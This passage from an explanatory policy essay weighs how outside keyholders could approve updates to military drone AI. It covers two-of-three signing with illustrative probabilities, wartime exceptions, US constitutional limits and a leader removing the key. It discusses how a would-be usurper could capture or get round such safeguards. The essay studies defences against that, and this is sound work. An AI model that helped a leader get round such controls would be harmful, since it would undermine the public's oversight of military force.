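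Deadlock is still possible, and a leader might gain control over the person with the veto. The number of keys affects both risks. In this illustration, each outside keyholder has a 10% chance of signing whatever the leader wants and, separately, a 10% chance of blocking a sound update.

| Outside signatures required | Chance that a harmful update passes | Chance that a sound update fails |
|---|---|---|
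| One, from a single keyholder | 10% | 10% |
| All three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring any two of three keyholders is the best choice here, and it still works if one is ill or out of reach. The figures depend on the keyholders acting independently. If one party chose all three, the leader might capture them together, so a legislature, a court and an opposition party could each appoint one. A captured keyholder cannot release an update alone, because the military's own two signatures are still required.

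Wartime delay is a serious objection to requiring the outside key for every release. The key should be required only for changes to the authority core, which might change once a year, and the military should handle weekly retraining itself. Some urgent changes would still need the key, for example if an invasion forced drones to fight over their own country's cities. German law lets the government send troops first when danger is imminent and ask parliament afterwards. A similar exception for software is risky because many coups begin with a declared emergency, and the Soviet plotters called themselves an emergency committee. A safer rule would let commanders tighten the limits immediately but require two outside keyholders to approve any loosening. One of the keyholders would always be on duty, and the looser limits would expire after a few days.

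In the United States, the hardest objection is constitutional. The president is commander in chief, and his lawyers would argue that Congress cannot give someone else a veto over his weapons. Congress can reply that the Constitution lets it fund the armed forces and make rules for them, and that deciding which software they may use is different from commanding them in battle. But Supreme Court decisions limit who could hold the veto. In 1983 the court ruled that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions by the vote of a single chamber. In 1986 it ruled that the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) cannot exercise executive power, because Congress can remove him. So GAO could verify an update, but it probably could not hold a key that blocks one.

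It would be legally safer to forbid spending on any new authority core until Congress has had the verifier's report for 30 days. Congress already requires advance notice of large arms sales, though the president can waive the waiting period in an emergency. Countries with other constitutions have more freedom. Germany's constitutional court, for example, ruled in 1994 that armed missions abroad require parliament's consent.

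Finally, a leader willing to break the law could order engineers to remove the outside key. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might dismantle many of its safeguards, but argues that some would-be usurpers act only when they see an easy opportunity. If removing the key meant opening every drone by hand, the leader would need hundreds of mechanics to help, and any of them could refuse or warn the public.
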